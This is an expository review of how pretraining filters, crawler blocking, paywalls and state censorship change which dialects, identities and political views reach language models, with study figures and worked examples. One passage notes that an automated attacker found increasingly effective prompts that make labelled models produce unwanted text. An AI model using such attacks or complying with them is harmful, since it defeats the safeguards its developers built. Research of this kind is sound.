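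The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One steering method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but multiplied it by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. To isolate the effect of dialect, they also used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in White-aligned and African American English. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions as on the White-aligned ones. Under the strongest setting of another steering method, it was almost 400 times as high.

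People then compared the models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect. The detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the tweet was in African American English. Xu and colleagues blame two problems with the labels. Annotators mistake the dialect for abuse, and many abusive comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to treat mentions of those minorities as a sign of toxicity.

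### Text that resembles the reference set

Quality classifiers don't need toxicity labels, but their developers have to choose reference texts. GPT-3's developers trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers are useful here because researchers can link them to data about their locations.

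The classifier's scores depended heavily on subject and style. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a score by 5 points, while doubling an article's length raised it by 9. A rancher's short personal account of a drought would therefore tend to score lower than a long column on national politics. The scores were a poor guide to accuracy, since articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar ones.

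Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban places scored higher on average, but each effect was modest. Doubling local home values raised the score by about 1 point, as did a 14-percentage-point increase in the urban share of a county's population. Together, school and local characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

In an additional analysis, Gururangan and colleagues included the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote. With the other factors held constant, a Republican share 10 points higher was associated with a quality score about 1.1 points lower. Home values and rural population were then no longer statistically significant, because they are correlated with voting. The researchers left voting out of their main analysis because they thought wealth and geography explained students' writing better than parents' politics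 did. Selecting text by the classifier's scores could favour places that vote Democratic, though the result doesn't show that the classifier penalises conservative opinions.

Small differences in average scores matter more when a filter is strict. Suppose scores for rural and urban articles follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the rural average is 0.05 lower. A filter that keeps the top 9% of urban articles would keep only 5.6% of rural ones. If the two groups were the same size before filtering, urban articles would make up 62% of what remained. GPT-3's developers used the scores to decide how often to sample pages, which is milder than a strict cutoff.

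In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten quality and language filters on a much wider range of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites that include pages where the owners describe themselves, then scored another page from each site. Classifiers that used pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia as references favoured news sites, while those that used Wikipedia itself favoured subjects such as research, film and music. For many of the quality classifiers, a site's topic mattered more than its location or whether it belonged to a person or an organisation.

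These preferences affect occupations differently. On a rebuilt version of GPT-3's classifier, 38% of pages by news correspondents scored in the top tenth of all pages, while 33% of pages by home inspectors scored in the bottom tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, most filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, which were often shorter and more repetitive.

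Language filters disproportionately removed English pages from Asia. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as a page associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained names that the filter misclassified as another language, and others included translations. A developer who wanted only English text could therefore lose views from Asia that were written in English.

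### African American English in open corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American English with the dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues had used. The classifier labeled 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, as African American English, and 0.007% of those in the original RedPajama.

The contrast is especially large between FineWeb and its educational selection, FineWeb-Edu. The classifier labelled about 0.03% of a FineWeb sample as African American English but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, so the educational filter seems to have cut the dialect's share of documents to roughly a thirtieth. In C4, the word list reduced the number of documents with this label by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, which is fairly close to the earlier estimate of 42%.

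However, the classifier is often wrong. Three native speakers of African American English read a selection of C4 texts that it had labelled as the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of texts with a classifier score between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those that scored at least 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The removal rates therefore cover both African American English and pages that only share some of its vocabulary.

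Even text with features of the dialect often wasn't typical of its speakers. The annotators thought 51% of such texts in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be by a person at all, and others included corporate social media posts that imitated the dialect. At least 12% of the documents labelled as the dialect also overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on this corpus could learn advertisers' imitations of Black Americans along with how Black Americans write.

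The word list also changed which features of the dialect remained. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "He running", was the most common feature before filtering but was much less common afterwards. The use of such features varies with region and class, so the filter may affect some speakers more than others.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to keep White mainstream English than African American English. But the African American English texts in this test were those that scored at least 0.8 on the dialect classifier, and the annotators had confirmed fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range. Part of the difference may therefore come from how filters treat lyrics and lists of artists. That could also explain why two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, since Lucy and colleagues found that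 such filters favour pages about music.

### Mentions of men and women

Few developers publish enough detail for others to test their filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training corpora and identified eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of training data, from word lists to human selection of sources. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no such approach. Others described one only in general terms.

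The researchers tested seven published or reproducible filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They matched names in the text to Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

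| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
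| Quality, Reddit links as reference | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed mentions of women at higher rates, though the Perspective API treated the groups almost equally. Quality filters removed far more text and affected mentions of men most. A pipeline that combined a quality filter with C4's word list could therefore increase women's share of mentions, even though the word list alone would reduce it.

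The word lists are crude. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that the most frequent match for C4's list was "dick", which is also a man's first name. "Married to" was among the five most frequent matches for the slur list. But some of the imbalance reflects the purpose of the filters. Among Western women, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of pornographic actors most often, although this wasn't one of the most common occupations among the women in the samples.

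Quality filters were also poor at removing abuse. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences, but 90.5% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. The flagged sentences' share of the text therefore rose by about 6% with the Wikipedia filter and 26% with the Reddit filter. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that quality filtering can make a model's output more toxic.

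These figures cover people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so they may not apply to less well-known people. They also understate how many names are removed from C4, where one blocklisted word anywhere on a page removes the whole page.

### An audit of filters and guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the audit whose annotators worried about losing political viewpoints, examined mentions of identities rather than of named individuals. It tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are programs that check a finished model's inputs and outputs. The table shows the percentage of sentences each filter or guardrail flagged.

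| Filter or guardrail | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 |

C4's word list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often. The slur list flagged them less often, apparently because it contains few words related to transgender people. The two classifiers flagged the groups at almost the same rate. In the audit, the word list also flagged more mentions of women (61.4%) than of men (47.3%).

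According to the audit, these rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. They therefore mainly show which filter was responsible, not what share of all mentions on the web was removed. Suppose the four filters together flag 400 of 10,000 cisgender mentions and 200 of 10,000 transgender mentions. At the audit's rates, the word list would account for 194 of the cisgender mentions and about 154 of the transgender ones. It would then remove cisgender mentions more often, even though its rate in the table is much higher for transgender mentions.

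Even that description of the sample is doubtful. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions would add up to at least 100%, but they add up to only 77%. The much lower removal rates in Stranisci and Hardmeier's study, which didn't preselect flagged sentences, are a better guide to how much text a filter deletes.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the audited sentences and decided which ones they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a description of how doctors examine warts, which one student wanted to keep as health information.

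Those percentages don't show how often the filters are wrong on ordinary web text, because the researchers oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be harder to judge. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.46). A larger and more varied group might have judged some sentences differently.

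The students cited the value of a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54 sentences and politically slanted framing as a reason to remove 17. One sentence accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in future voters. It passed all four pretraining filters, but all three guardrails flagged it. A viewpoint can therefore remain in the training data and still be missing from a product's answers. Researchers who test a finished assistant for substitution should switch off its guardrails where they can, or they may mistake blocked answers for an effect of the training data.

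### Do the model's views change?

The strongest evidence that filters remove text by particular groups concerns C4's word list and African American English, though the dialect labels are unreliable. The effects on text from rural and poorer places are smaller. The clearest evidence that filters remove text about particular groups is that C4's filtering removed pages mentioning sexual orientations. The imbalance between text about men and text about women varies with the filter.

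The evidence that a model's opinions then move towards those of the remaining groups is much weaker. None of these studies compared the opinions of a model trained on filtered text with those of a model trained on unfiltered text. Xu and colleagues came closest to measuring an effect on behaviour, but their detoxified models mainly became worse at continuing tweets in African American English. The models changed the subject, which suggests that they had lost an ability rather than adopted another group's views.

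Dodge and colleagues compared sentiment in C4 with bias in a model's answers. They gave UnifiedQA, which was built on a model pretrained on C4, 294,000 questions that required a choice between people of two ethnicities, such as which of them was a bad driver. The answers tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This gap of 7.5 points was only 4.5 points in the corpus's New York Times articles, and it was absent in those from Al Jazeera.

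Removing Al Jazeera would make the remaining text slightly less favourable to Arabs by comparison, and the model too if its attitudes follow such averages. But Dodge and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that the text caused the model's bias. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, removing Reddit shifted racial bias in no consistent direction.

Many opinions would probably also change little. People who share a dialect or an identity disagree about politics, so removing some of their text needn't remove one side of an argument. The amounts of text removed are also small. Suppose every page labelled African American English in C4 had a stance of 1, meaning full support for a policy, and all other pages averaged 0. Cutting the dialect's share from 0.11% to 0.07% would lower the corpus's average by 0.0004. The effect could be much larger on a question that Black writers discuss far more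 than others.

A strict quality filter could have a larger effect across many subjects. In the earlier example, filtering raised the urban share of newspaper articles from 50% to 62%. Suppose, with values invented for illustration, that rural articles had an average stance of 0.4 on a policy and urban ones −0.4. The overall average would then fall from 0 to about −0.1, a substitution effect that would occur even though no one had filtered for politics.

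Filtering changes the balance of views in text about a group when it removes a larger share of one side's pages than the other's. Suppose a corpus has 60 pages that support same-sex marriage and 40 that oppose it. A word list that deletes 30% of each leaves the balance unchanged. If it deletes half of the supportive pages and a tenth of the opposing ones, 30 supportive and 36 opposing pages remain, so most of the remaining pages oppose same-sex marriage. Counting deleted mentions of "gay" doesn't show whether the balance has changed.

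C4 is unusually convenient for testing whether filtering by a word list changes a model's stances, because Dodge and colleagues published the dataset both with and without the filter. Researchers could first classify the stances of the 30 million deleted pages, without training a new language model. They could then train several models on each version and compare their answers to questions about same-sex marriage, policing and sex education. As a control, they could train models on a third version with the same number of pages deleted at random.

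## What remains when publishers or governments keep text out?

Publishers and governments, not just model developers, create gaps in training data. Many news publishers now tell AI companies not to collect their web pages with automated crawlers. Some governments restrict what people can publish or what developers can train on. Researchers know much more about how these restrictions change the available text than about how they change a model's opinions.

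### Which sites turn crawlers away?

Site owners use a file called robots.txt to say which crawlers they want to allow on which pages. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that its training crawler, GPTBot, would follow these files, and publishers quickly began using them to exclude it.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses outlets' politics and accuracy. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Archived files show that the gap widened between September 2023 and May 2025, as the share rose from 23% to nearly 60% for reputable sites but only from 4.6% to 9.2% for misinformation sites.

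Unequal blocking changes the mix of text a crawler collects, even if nobody publishes anything new. In May 2025, 52.5% of the reputable sites and 4.8% of the misinformation sites barred GPTBot. Suppose reputable sites supply 90 of every 100 pages on a subject, misinformation sites supply the other 10, and sites that block the crawler publish as much as those that don't. A crawler that complies with the blocks would collect about 43 reputable pages and 9.5 misinformation pages, so misinformation would rise from 10% of the text to 18%.

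However, misinformation sites are less open than their robots.txt files suggest. Some servers refuse any request labeled as coming from an AI crawler, regardless of what robots.txt allows. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused them.

### Do partisan outlets block less?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined political lean as well as accuracy. They used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for 3,668 outlets. For a broader set of about 15,200 sites, they used earlier data on how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared links to each site on Twitter.

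| Type of site | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Outlets rated neutral | 58.0% |
| Outlets rated left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Outlets rated right-leaning | 4.1% |
| Outlets with high factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Outlets with low factual accuracy | 3.7% |
| Sites shared by both parties' voters | 18.5% |
| Sites shared mostly by Democrats | 7.3% |
| Sites shared mostly by Republicans | 7.0% |

Sites near the political centre block the most on both measures. Left-leaning outlets block almost five times as often as right-leaning ones according to the outlet ratings, so blocking should shift the remaining text to the right. The audience data instead suggest that both sides should gain about equally, which could make a corpus more polarised without changing its average position on a left-right scale.

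Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for a change over time in FineWeb, the web corpus from which Penedo and colleagues selected their educational text. Sites with a strongly partisan audience supplied 27.7% of the text in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025. These percentages probably count only text from sites with an audience score, since the scores cover only a tiny fraction of the web.

Blocking could account for most of that increase. If 18.5% of the balanced text and about 7% of the partisan text had disappeared, the partisan share would have risen from 27.7% to 30.4%. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the change, and partisan sites may have published more. They also report much larger increases when they compare the periods before and after 2023, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

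The "partisan" label is also loose. Word pairs unusually common on the sites shared by Democrats included "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the US medical research agency, while those on the sites shared by Republicans included "Jesus" with "God". Some of the growing share may therefore be university news and religious writing rather than political argument.

A developer who monitored only quality scores would have missed the shift, because the average share of FineWeb text that met the educational filter's threshold rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

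Neither study trained a model or tested one's opinions. They measured permissions and, in the case of FineWeb, a modest change in text.

### How blocked text still gets in

Some publishers block most AI companies but sell access to one. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the Journal's owner, Dow Jones, began barring every crawler it hasn't approved in May 2026. Its list of more than 60 approved crawlers includes three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with Dow Jones's parent company worth over $250 million. The same robots.txt file can therefore leave a gap in one company's training data but not in another's. Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers bar all crawlers by default, though far more block particular AI crawlers by name.

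Compliance is voluntary, and Deck notes that the AI search company Perplexity has used disguised crawlers to get around the files.

Older crawls matter even more, because developers who respect robots.txt at all usually apply the rules in force when a page was collected, according to *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open models. Unusually, the Apertus developers applied the rules of January 2025 to text collected since 2013. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the text collected before 2024 for FineWeb's educational selection came from pages that sites now bar Common Crawl from collecting. Blocking probably has its largest effect on recent controversies, since models can still learn about older ones from articles collected before the sites closed.

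Blocking may soon become easier. Publishers have had to name each company's crawler separately, and the reputable sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' study named 15.5 crawlers on average. In November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced support for a single robots.txt entry for refusing all AI training, according to ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (2026). If small sites adopt it too, the gap in blocking between large newspapers and other sites could narrow.

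### Training without the news

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) did train models with and without the blocked text for *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They started with FineWeb's educational selection and removed every document from sites whose robots.txt file barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8%. The overall mix changed little, though the shares of news articles and of science and technology fell and the share of personal blogs rose.

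The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. They trained a third model on a corpus that also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the text. Average scores on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning were 42.5% for the full corpus, 42.8% without the blocked sites, and 42.6% without the blocked sites or the news publishers. Removing the publishers caused no drop even on questions about political claims. The models trained without the blocked sites were worse at resisting false claims written to deceive them, which the researchers attribute partly to the loss of newspaper articles.

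Republished articles help explain the small effect. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a run of 50 words with the New York Times website. These made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the filtered one, about three-quarters as much. The educational filter had already removed some news, so removing publishers from an ordinary web crawl might have a larger effect.

Fan and colleagues removed many outlets from pretraining in a controlled way, but they measured knowledge, not opinions. A model can lose a newspaper's view of an event and still learn the facts from a blog or a reprint that makes different arguments. Asking the three models about taxes, policing and immigration would be an easy first test for substitution.

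### Free state news and paid independent news

Paywalls may also favour governments. Waight and colleagues, whose experiments showed that state-scripted news can change a model's answers, note that state-owned outlets haven't faced the financial pressure that has weakened commercial journalism. They suggest this helps explain why state outlets often leave their articles free to read, which makes crawlers more likely to collect them. Independent newspapers increasingly charge readers, block crawlers or sue AI companies.

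The argument is plausible, but Waight and colleagues didn't measure how much paywalls change the text in a corpus. They did test for a related pattern in commercial models' answers, using 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its own language tended to be to its government, relative to the answers in English. This is a correlation, and it can't separate the effect of missing criticism from that of abundant official text.

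### Baidu Baike and Wikipedia

The best-known study of censorship and training text, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), predates chatbots. It compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since 2015, with Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia whose staff review edits before publication.

China's block of Wikipedia strengthened a rival encyclopedia, Baidu Baike. Wikipedia lost about 3 million page views a day, and an earlier block had led even users outside mainland China to contribute less. Baidu Baike grew to 16 times Wikipedia's size, which made it attractive as training data. Restricting one source thus also changed how much people wrote elsewhere. The averaging model leaves out this kind of substitution because it assumes that removing a source doesn't change the amount of text in the others.

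Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Other researchers had trained one set on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. For each political word t, Yang and Roberts calculated

s(t) = average cos(t, positive words) − average cos(t, negative words)

where cos is higher when two words' lists point in more similar directions. They used two sets of positive and negative words. One reflected themes of Chinese propaganda, such as stability against chaos, and the other came from a general dictionary of praise and criticism. The table gives the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. A negative number means that Baidu Baike's associations were less favourable than Wikipedia's.

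| Subject | Propaganda themes | General praise and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Protest and other collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Dissidents and others the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most results are what we would expect from censorship, but the two measures give conflicting results on dissidents. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike has too little text about these people to give their names clear associations. Wikipedia is much smaller than Baidu Baike, yet it had more pages linking to two-thirds of the 18 people they checked. Censorship thus seems to have had two different effects, a less favourable view of democracy and a lack of information about dissidents.

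Yang and Roberts also used the embeddings to train programs that label news headlines as positive or negative, with the same example headlines for both sets of embeddings. Overall accuracy was similar, but the programs based on Baidu Baike rated headlines about freedom and protest more negatively. In one headline, Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. A program based on Baidu Baike labelled it negative, while the Wikipedia version labelled it positive.

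These are measured differences in a program's behaviour, though classifying a headline's tone isn't the same as expressing an opinion. Yang and Roberts also stress that they can't isolate the effect of censorship, because the encyclopedias have different writers and readers.

### China's limit on prohibited content

China now regulates training sources directly. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Developers must check a random sample from each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, they must check again against the same limit and then filter whatever remains. Geopolitechs' *China further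 clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* traces the 5% threshold to a draft from October 2023.

Some of the prohibited content is political. A draft companion standard on training data counts criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem, according to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

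The limit applies to whole sources, which can be single web domains, so it also removes permitted text. If 60 of 1,000 posts on a forum like Fencepost, the hypothetical ranchers' forum, contained prohibited views, a developer would have to exclude all 1,000. A larger site with 4% prohibited content could still be used after filtering.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the text this rule removes, or compared models trained with and without it. The introduction to the English translation questions how enforceable the standard's stricter requirements are.

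### What Chinese models' refusals can show

Finished models differ greatly, but mostly in whether they answer at all. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

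Developers usually teach models to refuse politely in post-training, so missing text is a poor explanation for most of the refusals. A model that lacks information tends to invent something instead. Kocur's historical Polish model invented an answer about the Berlin Wall, and one Chinese model similarly described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

Pan and Xu found two other patterns that suggest causes other than the training text. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics. Neither pattern rules out that the data had an effect, since a Chinese developer could filter English text as well. Pan and Xu describe their study as observational and don't claim to have shown that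 regulation caused the refusals.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) used more closely matched requests. Chinese models were more likely to refuse a request about China than an otherwise identical one about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often, even for peaceful activities supporting the government. Chinese corpora contain plenty of text supporting the government, so those refusals look more like a learned rule than a gap in knowledge. The study couldn't isolate which stage of development was responsible.

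Restrictions of this kind can be part of the model itself, as well as filters that a company adds to its online service. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the restrictions of DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on its answers. Models from outside China have restrictions too. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures and found refusals or selective omissions in all three groups, mostly suited to the provider's home audience.

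The Chinese standard makes the causes hard to separate because a developer who follows it changes both the corpus and the assistant's behaviour. Besides limiting training sources, the standard suggests extra post-training for safety and requires models to refuse questions that clearly seek prohibited content.

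## Is it better to remove text, rebalance it or add to it?

Developers can reduce a viewpoint's influence on a model without deleting its sources. They can train the model on less text from both sides, add text from the other side, label the text, or correct the model in post-training. The best approach depends partly on the goal, because common definitions of political balance conflict.

### What counts as balanced?

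Suppose a corpus contains 600 forum posts of 200 tokens each that favour transferring federal land to the states, and 200 reports of 1,800 tokens each that oppose it. In a poll, 40% of people support the transfer and 60% oppose it. The table shows what a developer could keep to reach three kinds of balance.

| Goal | Posts in favour | Reports against | Share of documents in favour | Share of tokens in favour |
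|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 600 | 200 | 75% | 25% |
| Equal documents | 200 | 200 | 50% | 10% |
| Equal tokens | 600 | 67 | 90% | 50% |
| Tokens that match the poll | 600 | 100 | 86% | 40% |

In the original corpus, documents supporting the transfer outnumber those opposing it three to one, but the opposing documents contain three times as many tokens. Equalising either count makes the other more lopsided. It isn't clear which count matters more for a model's opinions. Pretraining gives every token the same weight, which favours the longer reports opposing the transfer, but most of a report may be background that supports neither side.

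Matching a corpus to public opinion also requires choosing whose opinion to match. In surveys, average political stance varies considerably between European countries, but Weeber and colleagues found few differences between languages when they asked six models policy questions in five Western languages. A corpus matched to American polls could still match German polls poorly.

Another definition depends only on whether a model treats both sides equally, not on what is in the corpus. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models the same requests about opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. One judge model compared the framing of the two answers, and another scored how helpful each answer was. Both scores are necessary because a model could treat the sides alike by hedging on everything, or be helpful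 while adopting the slant of every request. A model could pass both tests and still oppose the land transfer.

A model that treats political subjects evenly can still treat users differently depending on their politics. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) simulated left-wing and right-wing users who defended the same positions over five turns, with reasons typical of each side. After adjustment for other differences, four Qwen and Llama models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing users' arguments. Some of that gap may reflect the reasons the users gave rather than their politics.

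### Should developers filter opinions at all?

Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in every dataset they studied, but they don't recommend equalising the two. They argue that real neutrality is impossible, since giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including defences of Nazism. They want developers to document what a corpus contains, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its data. Documentation would also let outsiders measure what a filter had removed, though it wouldn't change a model's opinions.

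*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* objects more directly to filtering, because it risks censorship and exclusion from political participation. The study found that partisan text could make a model less fair even after hate speech was removed. A developer who tried to filter out that influence would have to delete ordinary political opinions. The paper instead suggests combining the predictions of models with different political leanings. This takes more computing power, and people may have to settle disagreements between the models. It also suits classification better than conversation, since there is no simple way to average two written replies.

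The worry about exclusion is most serious for people whose views rarely appear elsewhere. Removing Fencepost, the hypothetical ranchers' forum, could delete most of what ranchers themselves have written about grazing rules.

The main argument for filtering is that developers don't have to suppress what a model never learned. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) make a version of this argument in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They note that large models resist forgetting their training data, and conclude that training for good behaviour from the start works better than letting a model learn bad behaviour "and then attempt to unlearn it". However, they prefer labelling unwanted text to deleting it, because deletion can make a model less capable. There is also evidence that keeping some toxic text makes a model easier to correct later.

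Rathi and Radford argue for filtering as a way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, because their filtered models could still learn to refuse questions on the removed subject. A drawback is that developers can't finely control the model's behaviour on several removed subjects. Opinions would probably be harder to handle this way, because the model has to recognise what it never learned, and supporters and opponents of the land transfer use much the same vocabulary.

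### Removing, downweighting or adding sources

The table applies three approaches to the four-source example, assuming again that a model's stance is the average stance of the relevant text.

| Approach | Fencepost | Libertarian magazine | Conservationists' forum | Regional newspapers | Average stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30% | 40% | 15% | 15% | +0.24 |
| Remove Fencepost | 0% | 57% | 21% | 21% | 0 |
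| Halve the text from both forums | 19% | 52% | 10% | 19% | +0.21 |
| Add conservationists' posts | 21% | 29% | 39% | 11% | 0 |

Halving both forums barely changes the average because most of the share they lose goes to the magazine, which also supports the transfer. Downweighting two opposing sources equally can therefore also cause substitution, towards the largest moderate source.

Rebalancing a real corpus would also require large cuts. In Ceron and colleagues' sample of Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, 18,196 documents leaned left and 10,260 leaned right. Equalising them would mean deleting 44% of the left-leaning documents, although these are only 1.7% of the sample. The two sides concentrate on different subjects, so the text on any one subject could still be lopsided even if the totals were equal. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains models on a corpus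 rebalanced this way.

Adding text keeps the ranchers' arguments in the corpus, but to bring the average to 0, the developer would have to add 40 tokens from conservationists for every 100 relevant tokens already there, or show the model each existing conservationist post almost four times. The added text would also contain the conservationists' other opinions, so the model's answers about hunting or farm subsidies might change too.

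There is better evidence for adding text than for rebalancing it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about well-behaved AIs improved a model's behaviour more than removing most discussion of AI. Elbouanani and colleagues tested the effect of adding political text by training copies of two Qwen3 models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Other researchers had found that Grokipedia's content was further right than Wikipedia's. Elbouanani and colleagues matched the two sets by using 52,304 articles that appear in both encyclopedias.

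After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. After training on Grokipedia instead, it was 1.2 points less likely to do so. For the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. Because the articles covered the same topics, the choice of topics can't explain the difference. The models had already completed their original training when they received this text, which may have increased its influence. The test measured which users the models agreed with, so a gap near zero doesn't show that the models' own opinions were neutral.

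### Labelling text instead of deleting it

Korbak and colleagues prefer a method called conditional training. A classifier scores every sentence in the corpus, and the developer inserts a special marker, called a control token, before each one, using one marker for good text and another for bad. The model trains on all the text and learns which kind follows each marker. When people use the model, the developer starts its output with the "good" marker.

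Korbak and colleagues tested this on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Labels reduced the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Filtering also reduced unwanted output, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for code. Introducing the labels halfway through training worked less well than using them from the start. Even with labels throughout, an automated attacker found increasingly effective prompts over ten rounds, so the models could still be made to produce unwanted text.

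Unlike filtering, labelling leaves the mix of sources unchanged. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), which describes a similar method, counted 18% of the samples from one collection of books as toxic, compared with 0.1% of those from a collection of medical research grants. Deleting the toxic samples would therefore have shrunk the book collection far more than the grant collection.

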